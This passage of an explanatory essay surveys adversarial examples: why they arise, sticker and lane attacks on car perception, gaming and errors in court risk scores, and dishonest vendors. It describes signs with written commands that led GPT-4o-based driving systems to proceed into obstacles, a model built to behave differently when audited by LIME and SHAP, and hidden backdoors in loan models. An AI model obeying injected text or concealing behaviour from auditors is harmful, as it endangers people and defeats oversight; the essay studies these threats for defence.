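The four answers can combine in only 24 ways, so one can check every case by hand. If a court treats a score of 5 or 6 as high risk, changing one answer can move the score across that threshold in 22 of the 24 records. The two exceptions have no pending charge, no conviction, no older missed date and at most one recent missed date. Almost every possible record therefore meets the formal definition of having an adversarial example with an L0 limit of one answer.

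The PSA is not as fragile as an undefended image network. A classifier should ignore a faint pattern on a photograph of a stop sign, because the sign hasn't changed, but the PSA score should change after two recent missed hearings, which are a real reason to expect another. If somebody falsifies that entry, the PSA calculates the right score for a false record. A better formula couldn't fix this, so whoever controls the records has to protect them. An attacker also wouldn't need gradients or a substitute model, because the points table is public.

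Kurakin and colleagues wrote that "most existing machine learning classifiers are highly vulnerable" to adversarial examples. That was a fair summary of the image networks of 2016, but it is misleading about classifiers in general. Any rule that sorts inputs into categories has boundaries, and some change to an input will cross one. Image networks also have a much stranger weakness, because a change too small to matter to a person can cross a boundary from almost any starting point. Experiments on photographs are good evidence that classifiers used with cameras have this weakness, but almost no evidence that a four-item table does.

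How easily a small change can flip a classifier depends on the kind of input it takes, not on whether a court or a car uses it. Kleinberg's bail model, which combined many details of a criminal record, falls between classifiers with only a few inputs and those that take images. If a court gave whole case files to a language model, the risk would be closer to that of an image classifier, because a long text offers many places for small changes.

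### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have proposed many explanations and have not agreed on one. Four of them date from before 2020.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes can flip a network's answer because the network behaves almost linearly, so the changes add up as in the stop sign example. They argued that designers make networks this way because it makes them easier to train. The success of their one-step attack supports this explanation, as does their test of a very non-linear kind of network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre. That network still got 55.4% of adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Near-linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. Attacks work much better when the attacker recalculates the slopes after every small step, which would make no difference if networks were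 linear around each picture.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks learn fragile patterns, which help predict the right label in ordinary pictures but which people can't see and small changes can reverse. Their best evidence came from an experiment in which they altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. The new network learned to classify ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts that any theory has to explain. Ilyas and colleagues' theory would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since different networks can learn the same fragile patterns. Salvatore and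 colleagues accept the experimental evidence but doubt that the theory is complete, because robust networks differ from ordinary ones in much more than which patterns they ignore.

Classifiers may also be vulnerable because they are trained on too little data. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model, learning to classify robustly takes far more examples than learning to classify well on average. The number of examples needed grows at least with the square root of the number of values in each input, so quadrupling the pixels in an image at least doubles it. Defenders do get better results when they add computer-generated pictures to the training data, which shows that more data helps, but not that any realistic amount would be enough.

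The fourth explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, where each dimension is one input number, even rare errors can lie close to almost every input. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture were an independent draw from a standard bell curve, and a classifier were wrong on 1% of such pictures. At least 99% of pictures would then lie within a distance of 4.7 of a misclassified one, however the errors were arranged. A typical picture would lie about 388 from the centre, so a change of roughly 1% would be enough to reach an error from almost any picture. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and in 2018 several groups used it to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for certain kinds of data.

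Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that real photographs are not that kind of data. They took pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, and found that each class occupied a share of the space of possible images that shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. When they put their measurements into one of the main theorems, its lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example was negative, and so uninformative. Yet when they trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions, attacks got easier as resolution increased, as predicted, even against defended networks. They leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the design of the networks.

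A network can store more features (patterns it has learned to detect) than it has internal dimensions by letting their representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, which contain few features at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their combined overlap looks like strong evidence for something that isn't there. Gorton and Lewis built small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They found that more overlap made the networks more vulnerable and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of overlap.

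Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when their small artificial networks had room to keep every class separate. In image classifiers with ten classes squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap is therefore enough to make simple networks vulnerable, but real networks must have other weaknesses too.

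Salvatore and colleagues examined all the pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. Real photographs of one kind of object vary in only about 20 independent ways, or dimensions, while the pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 confidently gives the same label vary in more than 130,000. Most of those pictures look like random noise to a person. A set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every picture, so a photograph of a dog is almost always close to a picture the network would call a cat. Across 18 networks trained on much smaller pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions. Even the best had about 250, compared with about 10 for real photographs of that size by the same measure.

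This explanation fits the facts well, but it may partly restate them. If small changes can turn any picture into a "cat", then every picture must be close to one labelled "cat". A stronger test would be to train a network to shrink the set of pictures it labels "cat" and see whether attacks became harder. Nobody had done this with any of the 18 networks.

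## Whether such attacks work on cars in service

An attack on a car's sign classifier changes how the car drives only if it works from many distances and angles and in different lighting, and if the rest of the driving software does not correct the error. Most published experiments show only that a model gives wrong answers, and only a handful of researchers have tried such attacks on a car that people can buy.

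### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known demonstration. The researchers put black and white stickers that looked like ordinary graffiti on a real stop sign, which led a classifier to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They fixed a phone camera to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and ran every tenth image through the classifier. It misclassified the sign as a 45 mph limit in 84.8% of those images, but classified an unaltered stop sign correctly every time. A similar attack on a second classifier worked on 87.5% of images.

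The car in this test only carried the camera, although headlines at the time said that such stickers could confuse self-driving cars. The researchers had built both classifiers themselves and designed the stickers with full knowledge of them. The first classifier was trained to recognize 17 common US signs and was right on only 91% of its own test set. The researchers also cropped each image by hand around the sign. With rougher cropping, the first classifier gave the answer they wanted about 70% of the time and a wrong answer of any kind about 90% of the time.

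Cropping matters because a car has to find a sign before it can read it. Software that does both is called a detector. Another team reported in 2017 that altered signs did not fool the detectors of the day, but Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did.

Researchers still test many sign attacks in much the same way. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a newer attack. For its physical test, the researchers printed signs on A4 paper, photographed them from several distances and angles, and gave the pictures to four models.

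### Stickers on the road

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, reports attacks that misled a whole car. The lab tested a Tesla Model S running 2018 software, including Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane while a driver supervises.

Tencent Keen Security Lab first tried to make a Tesla miss a real lane line. This took marks so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the lab concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and half-hidden lines. But software that recognises a badly damaged line might also accept a few stray marks as a line, and Tesla's did. Some small stickers on the road at a junction led the car towards the lane for oncoming traffic.

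The stickers worked because the car relied only on what its cameras recognised as a lane. The team pointed out that the car could have ignored the false lane if it had had information about where the lane led. A detailed map, like the one in Waymo's cars, is one source of that information. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a later test in which researchers misled a Model S at night by projecting false lane lines from a drone.

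Tencent's team also made the car's automatic wipers start in dry weather by showing the car a specially designed picture on a screen. This was harmless, but unlike the stop sign experiment, it attacked a production car's own neural network.

Tesla called the lane test "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. This is a fair answer for a driver-assistance system if the driver is watching. It doesn't apply to a robotaxi, which has nobody at the wheel and whose remote assistants do not steer.

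### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on production cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Each car uses a camera to read stop signs, speed limits or both, and displays them to the driver.

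The researchers chose three attacks, including the improved version of Eykholt's, that had already transferred from one model to another in physical tests. All three use stickers to stop a car from detecting a real sign. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two public models and tested whether they also worked on the cars.

Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits. Testing these five pairings of car and sign with three attacks and two public models gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at the site's 5 mph limit. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

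| Car | Sign | Combinations that worked | Did the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the stickers had no effect in any run. In the other two, both against car 2's recognition of stop signs, they worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred to new models.

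The published success rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8% in its own paper, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its designers had made it work on an unnamed production car. One of the two successes came from Eykholt's attack, which had previously transferred only 18.9% of the time.

Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success. If the runs were independent, the 3/*n* formula used earlier for mileage gives an upper limit of about 4% on the average success rate of those attacks.

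Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. They also measured only what each car displayed, which doesn't show that a car would drive through a junction.

Car 2 is still worrying, because a low average across models does not protect its owners. An attacker who wanted to target a popular model could rent one and find out which stickers work, much as the researchers did. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer, but it is not known how many other models share it. That number affects whether a defence is worth its cost.

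### Hiding a sign and faking one

Three of the four cars kept signs in memory after they were removed. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, took it away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. The car behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for at most three seconds after last detecting it, but these cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its location.

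Memory makes it harder to hide a sign. If the car recognises the sign at any moment on the way, it will remember it, so the stickers have to work at every moment. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments. The chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach is *p*ⁿ, and the chance of getting the car to accept a fake one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten moments, this gives:

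| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that works on 90% of images would therefore hide a sign on only about one in three of a car's approaches to it, while an attack that works on 20% would usually be enough to fake a sign.

Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote among its images. Their stickers fooled the classifier in 84.8% of images, so they would fool a majority of ten independent images about 99% of the time. If the car instead remembered a sign after reading it correctly once, and correctly read any image the stickers didn't fool, the stickers would have to fool all ten images, which would happen only about 19% of the time.

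As with the school bus's stop arm, real moments are not independent, because consecutive images show the same stickers in nearly the same light. In simulated drives, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that failures tended to last for several images in a row. At the extreme, stickers might work either for the whole approach or not at all, and a 90% attack would then hide a sign 90% of the time and fake one just as often. The true chance that such an attack hides a sign is probably between 35% and 90%, and the gap between hiding and faking is smaller than in the table.

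The chance of success also changes with distance. Wang and colleagues tried Eykholt's attack on a model whose details they knew. It worked on every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but on only 10% of those from 5 to 10 metres. The average success rate was 56.8%, but they calculated that the attack would hide the sign from a car with memory only 6.6% of the time, because the car would usually recognise the sign at close range.

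Memory may not be the main reason the attacks failed. All six attacks on Car 1 failed even though it had no such memory, and Car 2, the only car that the stickers fooled, did have it. Wang and colleagues call memory "one potential major factor", and four cars are too few to support a stronger claim. The cars' software may also differ too much from the public models for most attacks to transfer.

The low success rate on real cars also covers only hiding signs, the harder task, because Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on those cars. For one pair of published attacks, they calculated that an attacker without inside knowledge would succeed 12.4% of the time at hiding a sign from a car with memory and 64.2% of the time at faking one. Tencent's team had also found it easier to fake lane lines than to hide them.

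The same calculation makes some improvements to the attacks look less useful. One refinement to a fake sign raised its success rate per image from below 70% to above 80%, but raised its estimated success rate against a car with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

### From a wrong label to wrong driving

Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call adversarial examples a "huge risk" to automated driving and list attacks on many of its tasks, from reading signs to predicting where other vehicles will go. This is good evidence that individual components are vulnerable, but the rest of the car may correct a component's mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete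 system with tracking, planning and control. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) adds that studies of driver assistance have largely overlooked emergency braking and the driver's reactions.

Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on several of these systems using recorded drives. When the attacker could alter the pixels of each image separately, the planned paths led to a collision 38.4% of the time. An attacker on a real street would need one fixed patch that works from every viewpoint, which is much harder, and with such a patch the rate fell to 13.6%. That rate would still be alarming on a road, but a recording can't show whether a moving car would have corrected its path in time.

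Many driverless cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on what cars perceive. Only six attacked the step that combines the sensors' data, and most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation. Sixteen papers proposed combining sensors as a defence but offered no evidence that it would stop the attack they had found.

Combining sensors does not make a car immune. Khan and colleagues cite a study that used specially designed objects to mislead camera, lidar and radar at once. They also simulated an attack that made the camera and lidar both detect the same nonexistent obstacle. They argue that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to keep the car safe. But fooling several sensors consistently is harder than fooling one, and most of the lidar and radar attacks in their review assume detailed knowledge of the target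 system.

Extra sensors help less with signs, so the map matters more. It can make up for a stop sign hidden by stickers and expose a fake one. But a car can't rely entirely on its map, or it would drive past a temporary stop sign at roadworks.

### Driving systems that can read

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text, such as a description of the road and a decision to stop. Because the model can read text in pictures, an attacker can place a written instruction in the camera's view.

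In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs containing short commands on targets including a driving system built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. The system made the decision they wanted 81.9% of the time on pictures they had not used to design the signs, compared with 2.1% without a sign.

They then printed signs and tried them on a small robotic vehicle with an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o wrongly decided to go forward in 4.3% of trials without a sign and in 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle. In one explanation, the model identified a risk of collision but then interpreted the sign as meaning it was safe to proceed.

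These signs differ from the usual adversarial examples because the change is large and anyone can read it. GPT-4o read the words correctly but wrongly followed them as instructions. Better text recognition may make a model easier to attack. The signs worked less well on InternVL, a model with public weights, and Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. Neither model had special training for driving, so a production system might be much better at distinguishing a traffic sign from a stranger's instruction.

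More conventional attacks work on these systems too, at least in simulation. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) observed that earlier attacks on them had mostly been digital, and proposed a physical camouflage pattern instead. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* found that patches misled all three camera-only systems it tested in a driving simulator. *Beyond Crash* (2026) aimed to divert a car onto a route of the attacker's choice, and its physical test used a Donkey Car, a small hobby vehicle. None of these experiments used a car in service, so the evidence on vision-language models is at roughly the same stage as the evidence on stop signs was in 2017.

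### Interference on real roads

People have tricked driverless cars in traffic, but the known cases are crude. In 2024 a prankster in Los Angeles fooled passing Waymo cars by standing at the roadside in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to *Így lehet nagyon csúnyán átverni az önvezető autókat* (2024), an article on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess. The article warns that a shirt showing a high speed limit might make a car speed up near a school. The prankster didn't test this, and a car with the correct limit on its map could ignore the shirt.

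As many as 50 empty Waymo cars had been driving in and out of a dead-end street in Atlanta in a single hour. Residents put a children's toy road sign at the entrance to keep the cars away, and eight got stuck, as Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* reports.

Neither trick required any knowledge of machine learning. This supports Gilmer and colleagues' point that people who want to disrupt traffic have easier ways to do it than designing an adversarial example. The T-shirt trick fakes a sign, which Wang's calculations suggest is the easier kind of attack.

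No one seems to have documented an adversarial example being used to attack a car in traffic. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the Tencent team's research. The lack of known cases suggests that successful attacks are rare, but it is weak evidence that they would fail, because nobody knows how many people have tried. Some attacks could have gone unnoticed. If stickers made a car miss a stop sign, the result would look much like an ordinary recognition failure, and an investigator might take the stickers for graffiti.

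## How a court risk score can be manipulated or corrupted

Changing a court risk score requires altering an official record, an interview answer, a criminal charge or the formula. Few people can do any of these, whereas anyone with a printer can put a sticker on a stop sign. Most of the people who can alter a score have a legitimate reason to handle the file, so their access alone would not arouse suspicion.

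| Who | Possible motive | Means | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | To go home with few conditions | False interview answers, if the tool uses interviews | Only if staff check the answers |
| Assessor | To help or punish someone, or to save time | Ticking the wrong box | Only if somebody rescores the case |
| Police or prosecutor | To keep someone in jail, or to gain leverage in plea talks | A more serious charge than the evidence supports | Rarely in one case, more easily across many |
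| Record-keeper | A bribe or a favour | Adding or deleting a missed hearing | Likely for a false entry that harms the defendant, unlikely for a deletion |
| Vendor | To win contracts, hide bias or sell favourable scores | A model that behaves differently under audit | Likely with a published points table, unlikely with a secret model |

### What defendants can change

A defendant can't lower a PSA score by giving false answers, because staff calculate it only from official records. But COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts and parole boards use, relies partly on a questionnaire. The person being assessed supplies some of the answers and an official fills in the rest, according to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Somebody who falsely claims to have a steady job might get a lower score, but would have to guess which answers matter. The vendor treats the weights as a trade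 secret, and according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questionnaire's 137 items don't affect the risk score.

If the formula were published, people would no longer have to guess how it works and could change whatever it measures. Research on strategic classification studies how a designer can allow for this in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game. The designer first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects every possible input. A person who knows the rule can then replace their true input *x* with another input *y*, at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 to that person and rejection −1, so they gain 2 by being accepted instead of rejected. A person who would be rejected therefore makes the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, provided it costs less than 2. The designer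 wants the final decisions to be correct for people's original inputs.

Their example is a school that finds pupils from homes with many books do better. If it admits children on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants families with at least 100 books, and every family is willing to buy up to 50 more. A cutoff of 100 would admit families who started with only 50. A cutoff of 150 would admit the right families, but those with 100 books would have to buy another 50 just to qualify. A court that made its threshold stricter to compensate for lying would similarly penalise honest defendants, who would get extra supervision unless they lied too.

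Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best rule under some assumptions about the burden of changing a record, but prove that in general even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is hard even to find a rule that no small adjustment would improve. Neither result matters much for the PSA's failure-to-appear score, because it has only 24 possible records. A computer could try all of the about 17 million ways to label each record high or low risk. It would be harder to estimate how much each change would burden a defendant.

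### Gaming and real improvement

In this model every change counts as gaming, because the designer wants the right answer for the original input. But a court should care whether the change is real. Suppose a court uses a questionnaire to ask 500 defendants whether they have a reliable way to get to court, and supervises those who answer no. At first 300 answer yes, of whom 20% miss court, and 200 answer no, of whom 40% miss court. The court then publishes the rule, and 100 people switch from no to yes. Assume supervision does not affect attendance.

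| What happens | People answering yes | Of those, missed court | Missed court, all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 300 | 60 (20%) | 140 (28%) |
| 100 people change only their answer | 400 | 100 (25%) | 140 (28%) |
| 100 people arrange transport, and it works | 400 | 80 (20%) | 120 (24%) |

The tool gives those 100 people the same scores whether they lied or found a lift. The court can tell which happened only by checking later who came to court. If they lied, people who answer "yes" now miss court more often than before, and the tool's predictions need correcting. If they found a lift, the predictions still hold and fewer people miss court.

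The PSA largely avoids this problem because it gives most of its failure-to-appear points for missed hearings. The obvious way for a defendant to keep the score low is to come to court, which is what the court wants. Ellis, the invented defendant with a score of 5, has a recent missed hearing that will count as an old one in about 16 months. If he misses no more hearings and nothing else changes, his score will then be 4.

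Evidence from federal prisons also suggests that lower scores can reflect real change. Those prisons use a tool called PATTERN to predict reoffending, and prisoners can lower their scores by completing courses and staying out of trouble. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports that people whose scores fell between their first and last assessments were less likely to reoffend. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) also found that changes in risk level were associated with differences in reoffending, although Labrecque and Hester also carried out the 2021 review. The link would probably be weaker if prisoners were taking courses only to improve their scores. But these findings don't show that the courses reduced reoffending, since people who had already decided to change may have been keener to enrol.

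### Charges that the police choose

Police officers can affect a PSA recommendation more easily than defendants can. When San Francisco tried out the tool in 2016 and 2017, the two six-point scores didn't depend on the current charge, but the final recommendation did. Ellis was under arrest for theft. If the police had booked him for robbery, which involves force or threats, he would have been put in the strictest category, "release not recommended", whatever his scores.

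Officers had wide discretion over the booking charge. The PSA report was due within 24 hours, but the district attorney typically took about 48 to review the charge. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, rebuilt the tool's rules in software and recalculated its recommendations using only the charges that had led to a conviction. In 27.4% of about 1,700 finished cases, the booking charges had produced a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. The booking charges automatically put 29.4% of people in the strictest category, compared with 8.7% under the conviction charges.

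Charges that didn't lead to a conviction triggered this automatic rule for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others. Final recommendations became stricter about equally often for both groups, but only because more Black defendants were already at or near the strictest level.

These figures don't show that the police inflated a quarter of their charges, because courts sometimes acquit guilty people and a defendant may plead guilty in one case to have another dropped. Lum and colleagues did not find that any officer had chosen a charge to influence the tool, but they warn that an officer could. A single inflated charge would look like an ordinary judgement call, so they suggest tracking how often the police choose the more serious of two similar charges.

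Newer versions of the PSA leave such rules to optional local guidance. Even without those rules, a weak charge can raise a person's later score. If prosecutors leave the charge open and the police arrest the person again, it counts as a pending charge and adds points to both totals.

### Mistakes in the records and the formula

Honest mistakes in justice risk scores are easy to find, but documented cases of deliberate tampering are not. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge followed the PSA's recommendation and released a man whom police had arrested for gun possession. Prosecutors later charged him over a killing that took place within days of his release, and he pleaded not guilty. According to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), the head of the organisation that ran the tool said its staff appeared to have miscounted the man's earlier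 days in jail, which gave the judge the wrong score. This happened even though the formula was simple and the judge could also see the man's criminal record.

A mistake in a risk assessment can be hard to correct even after an official acknowledges it. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with no disciplinary infractions for ten years, was refused parole in 2016 partly because of a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. The official who assessed him had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have notable disciplinary issues. Rodríguez compared his results with other prisoners' and found one whose answers differed from his only on that question. Another prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1 when an assessor changed the same answer to "no". Washington Monthly reports that a colleague of the official agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but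 nobody corrected it. The parole board released him in 2017 despite the score.

The prisoners had worked out part of a secret formula by comparing inputs and outputs, much as a black-box attacker does with an image classifier. They used what they learned to expose an error, but someone else could have used it to choose a false answer.

PATTERN has had errors in its instructions, its formula and its day-to-day scoring. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found four mistakes in the published scoring rules. One of them doubled the points women got for criminal history on the scale for violent reoffending. The developers had used the correct values when they tested the tool, so their good results were for a slightly different tool from the one in use. The Bureau of Prisons had to reassess 1,745 people whose risk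 levels these typos had changed.

The review also found mistakes in the data behind the formula. The developers had counted everyone who joined a course as having completed it, and had counted each day of work in a prison factory as a separate completed programme. Correcting these and other errors changed the weights for 37 of the 60 possible answers. It also moved 5,130 men, or 4.2%, across the line between low and medium risk, which affects whether prisoners can earn credits towards early release. The old formula had rated about 2,800 of them too high and about 2,300 too low.

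Staff also made errors when they scored people by hand. The National Institute of Justice later reported that for more than 20% of prisoners, the risk level on file differed from the one the bureau's software calculated. With so many discrepancies, people would be unlikely to notice a deliberate one.

Simpler rules should lead to fewer disagreements. In San Francisco, Lum and colleagues reproduced the PSA's final recommendation in 97.4% of cases, though they took the two main scores as given. Nearly all the mismatches involved people with a failure-to-appear score of 5 and a new-arrest score of 4, the same scores as Ellis. An extra rule applied to that combination, and staff seem to have interpreted it in different ways.

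When a formula is secret, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a score is wrong. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* identifies many people in Broward County, Florida, with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores. Staff might have entered their histories wrongly, or COMPAS might give criminal history less weight than expected.

Bad records can also make a tool harder to test, and missing or altered ones could make a failing tool appear to work. The release logs missing in New Mexico, for example, don't affect anyone's PSA score, but researchers need them to know how long a defendant was free and able to miss a hearing. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) found that datasets used to study pretrial tools can contain many measurement errors and biases.

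### A dishonest vendor

Unlike an assessor who corrupts one score by ticking the wrong box, a vendor could corrupt every score its model produces. An auditor might try to detect a biased model with LIME or SHAP, two popular programs for explaining a model's decisions. These programs submit many altered copies of a person's record to the model and identify which changes affect the score.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that these altered copies often look unrealistic. They built a model that first classifies each record as real or altered. If it classifies the record as real, it labels the person high risk if they are Black and low risk otherwise. If it classifies the record as altered, it ignores race and uses a meaningless feature that the researchers had added to the data.

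The experiment used the records of 6,172 Broward County defendants that ProPublica, a news organisation, had collected to study COMPAS, but it did not test COMPAS itself. LIME ranked the meaningless feature as the most important one for every defendant in the test set. SHAP did so for 84%, but in that version the disguised classifier gave about 9% of real defendants a different label from the one the racist rule would have given them.

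The attack assumes that auditors can submit records and see the answers but can't look inside the model. It also assumes that they trust the explanations and check little else. Counting the labels by race would have exposed this model, because it was designed to label every Black defendant high risk and nobody else. A subtler bias might go undetected by that check, since a difference between groups could also reflect a real difference in recorded risk.

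The disguise fails if the model can't tell altered copies from real records, so auditors could weaken it by making their copies more realistic. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to foil the attack.

Careful testing may not be enough either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, a secret way to change the model's answer. It then sells customers tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

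One way to hide a backdoor works with any model and relies on a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The company adds a step that looks for a valid signature in the small details of the application and changes the answer if it finds one. If the signature system is secure, an auditor who lacks the key and can only submit inputs and look at the answers has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. But somebody who could read the model's code might notice the extra step.

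Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a backdoor in some models can stay hidden even from an auditor who has the whole model and its training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses numbers that should have been random. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model that rely heavily on random numbers, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. It doesn't show that a company can hide a backdoor this well in every kind of model.

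The bank could defend itself by supplying the random numbers used in training and requiring proof that the company trained the model correctly. This works if the bank needs only computing power from the company, but is much harder if the company also designs the training. Training the finished model a little more does not reliably remove a backdoor. Adding random noise to each application can disable one, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's secret changes are.

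Later research has looked for ways around the problem. In 2025, Goldwasser and other colleagues published a paper on removing backdoors without detecting them. The title of a 2026 paper that cites it, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, suggests that backdoors an attacker plants by corrupting the training data need not be as well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues had also expected auditors to be able to detect such backdoors.

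No one could hide a backdoor in the PSA's failure-to-appear score, because an auditor can check all 24 possible records against the published table in a few minutes. A questionnaire with 40 questions and five possible answers to each has about 10²⁸ combinations, far too many to check. To use a backdoor in such a questionnaire, a defendant would still need to control enough of the answers to enter the secret code, or have help from the assessor.

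### Should courts publish the points?

A published table makes it much harder for a vendor to cheat and lets defendants find errors in their own scores. In San Francisco, the researchers could rebuild the tool from its published rules, which helped them reveal the effect of police charges. But published rules can contain errors, as PATTERN's did for months. The reviewers found the mistakes by comparing the rules with the developers' data and code.

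The main argument for secrecy is that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for accuracy but don't consider it a reliable defence, because a rule can leak or people can work it out from its decisions. That second way is how the prisoners identified question 19. Secrecy also made it harder for Rodríguez to show that the wrong answer mattered.

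Publishing a risk tool is most likely to encourage gaming when the tool relies on answers that nobody checks. Courts can reduce that risk by checking the answers or dropping the questions. Dropping them need not reduce accuracy much. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* cites several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as well as complex ones. A published list of charges that lead to detention could also help an officer who wants to keep somebody in jail, but officers who use the tool every day would probably learn the list anyway.

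For tools like the PSA, publishing the points seems clearly better. The inputs that matter most are official records, which defendants can't edit, and defendants can best avoid a record of missed hearings by attending their hearings.

### How far the adversarial argument applies to courts

Changing one entry in the record can change a PSA score, so the claim that small changes can defeat a classifier is true of courts in a narrow sense. Because the weakness lies in the record rather than the formula, courts need ordinary controls, such as a log of who changed each entry and a second person to rescore a sample of cases. These controls would also catch honest mistakes, which are much better documented than attacks.

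The argument applies more strongly to a secret model with many inputs, especially if it reads free text or unchecked answers. Auditors couldn't test every combination of inputs and would have to trust the vendor's account of how the model worked. Few courts are in this position yet, because advanced machine learning models are rare in this kind of risk assessment. A court considering buying one should insist on seeing the model and how the vendor trained it, and ask whether a published points table would predict just as well.

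## Training and proving robustness, and what it costs

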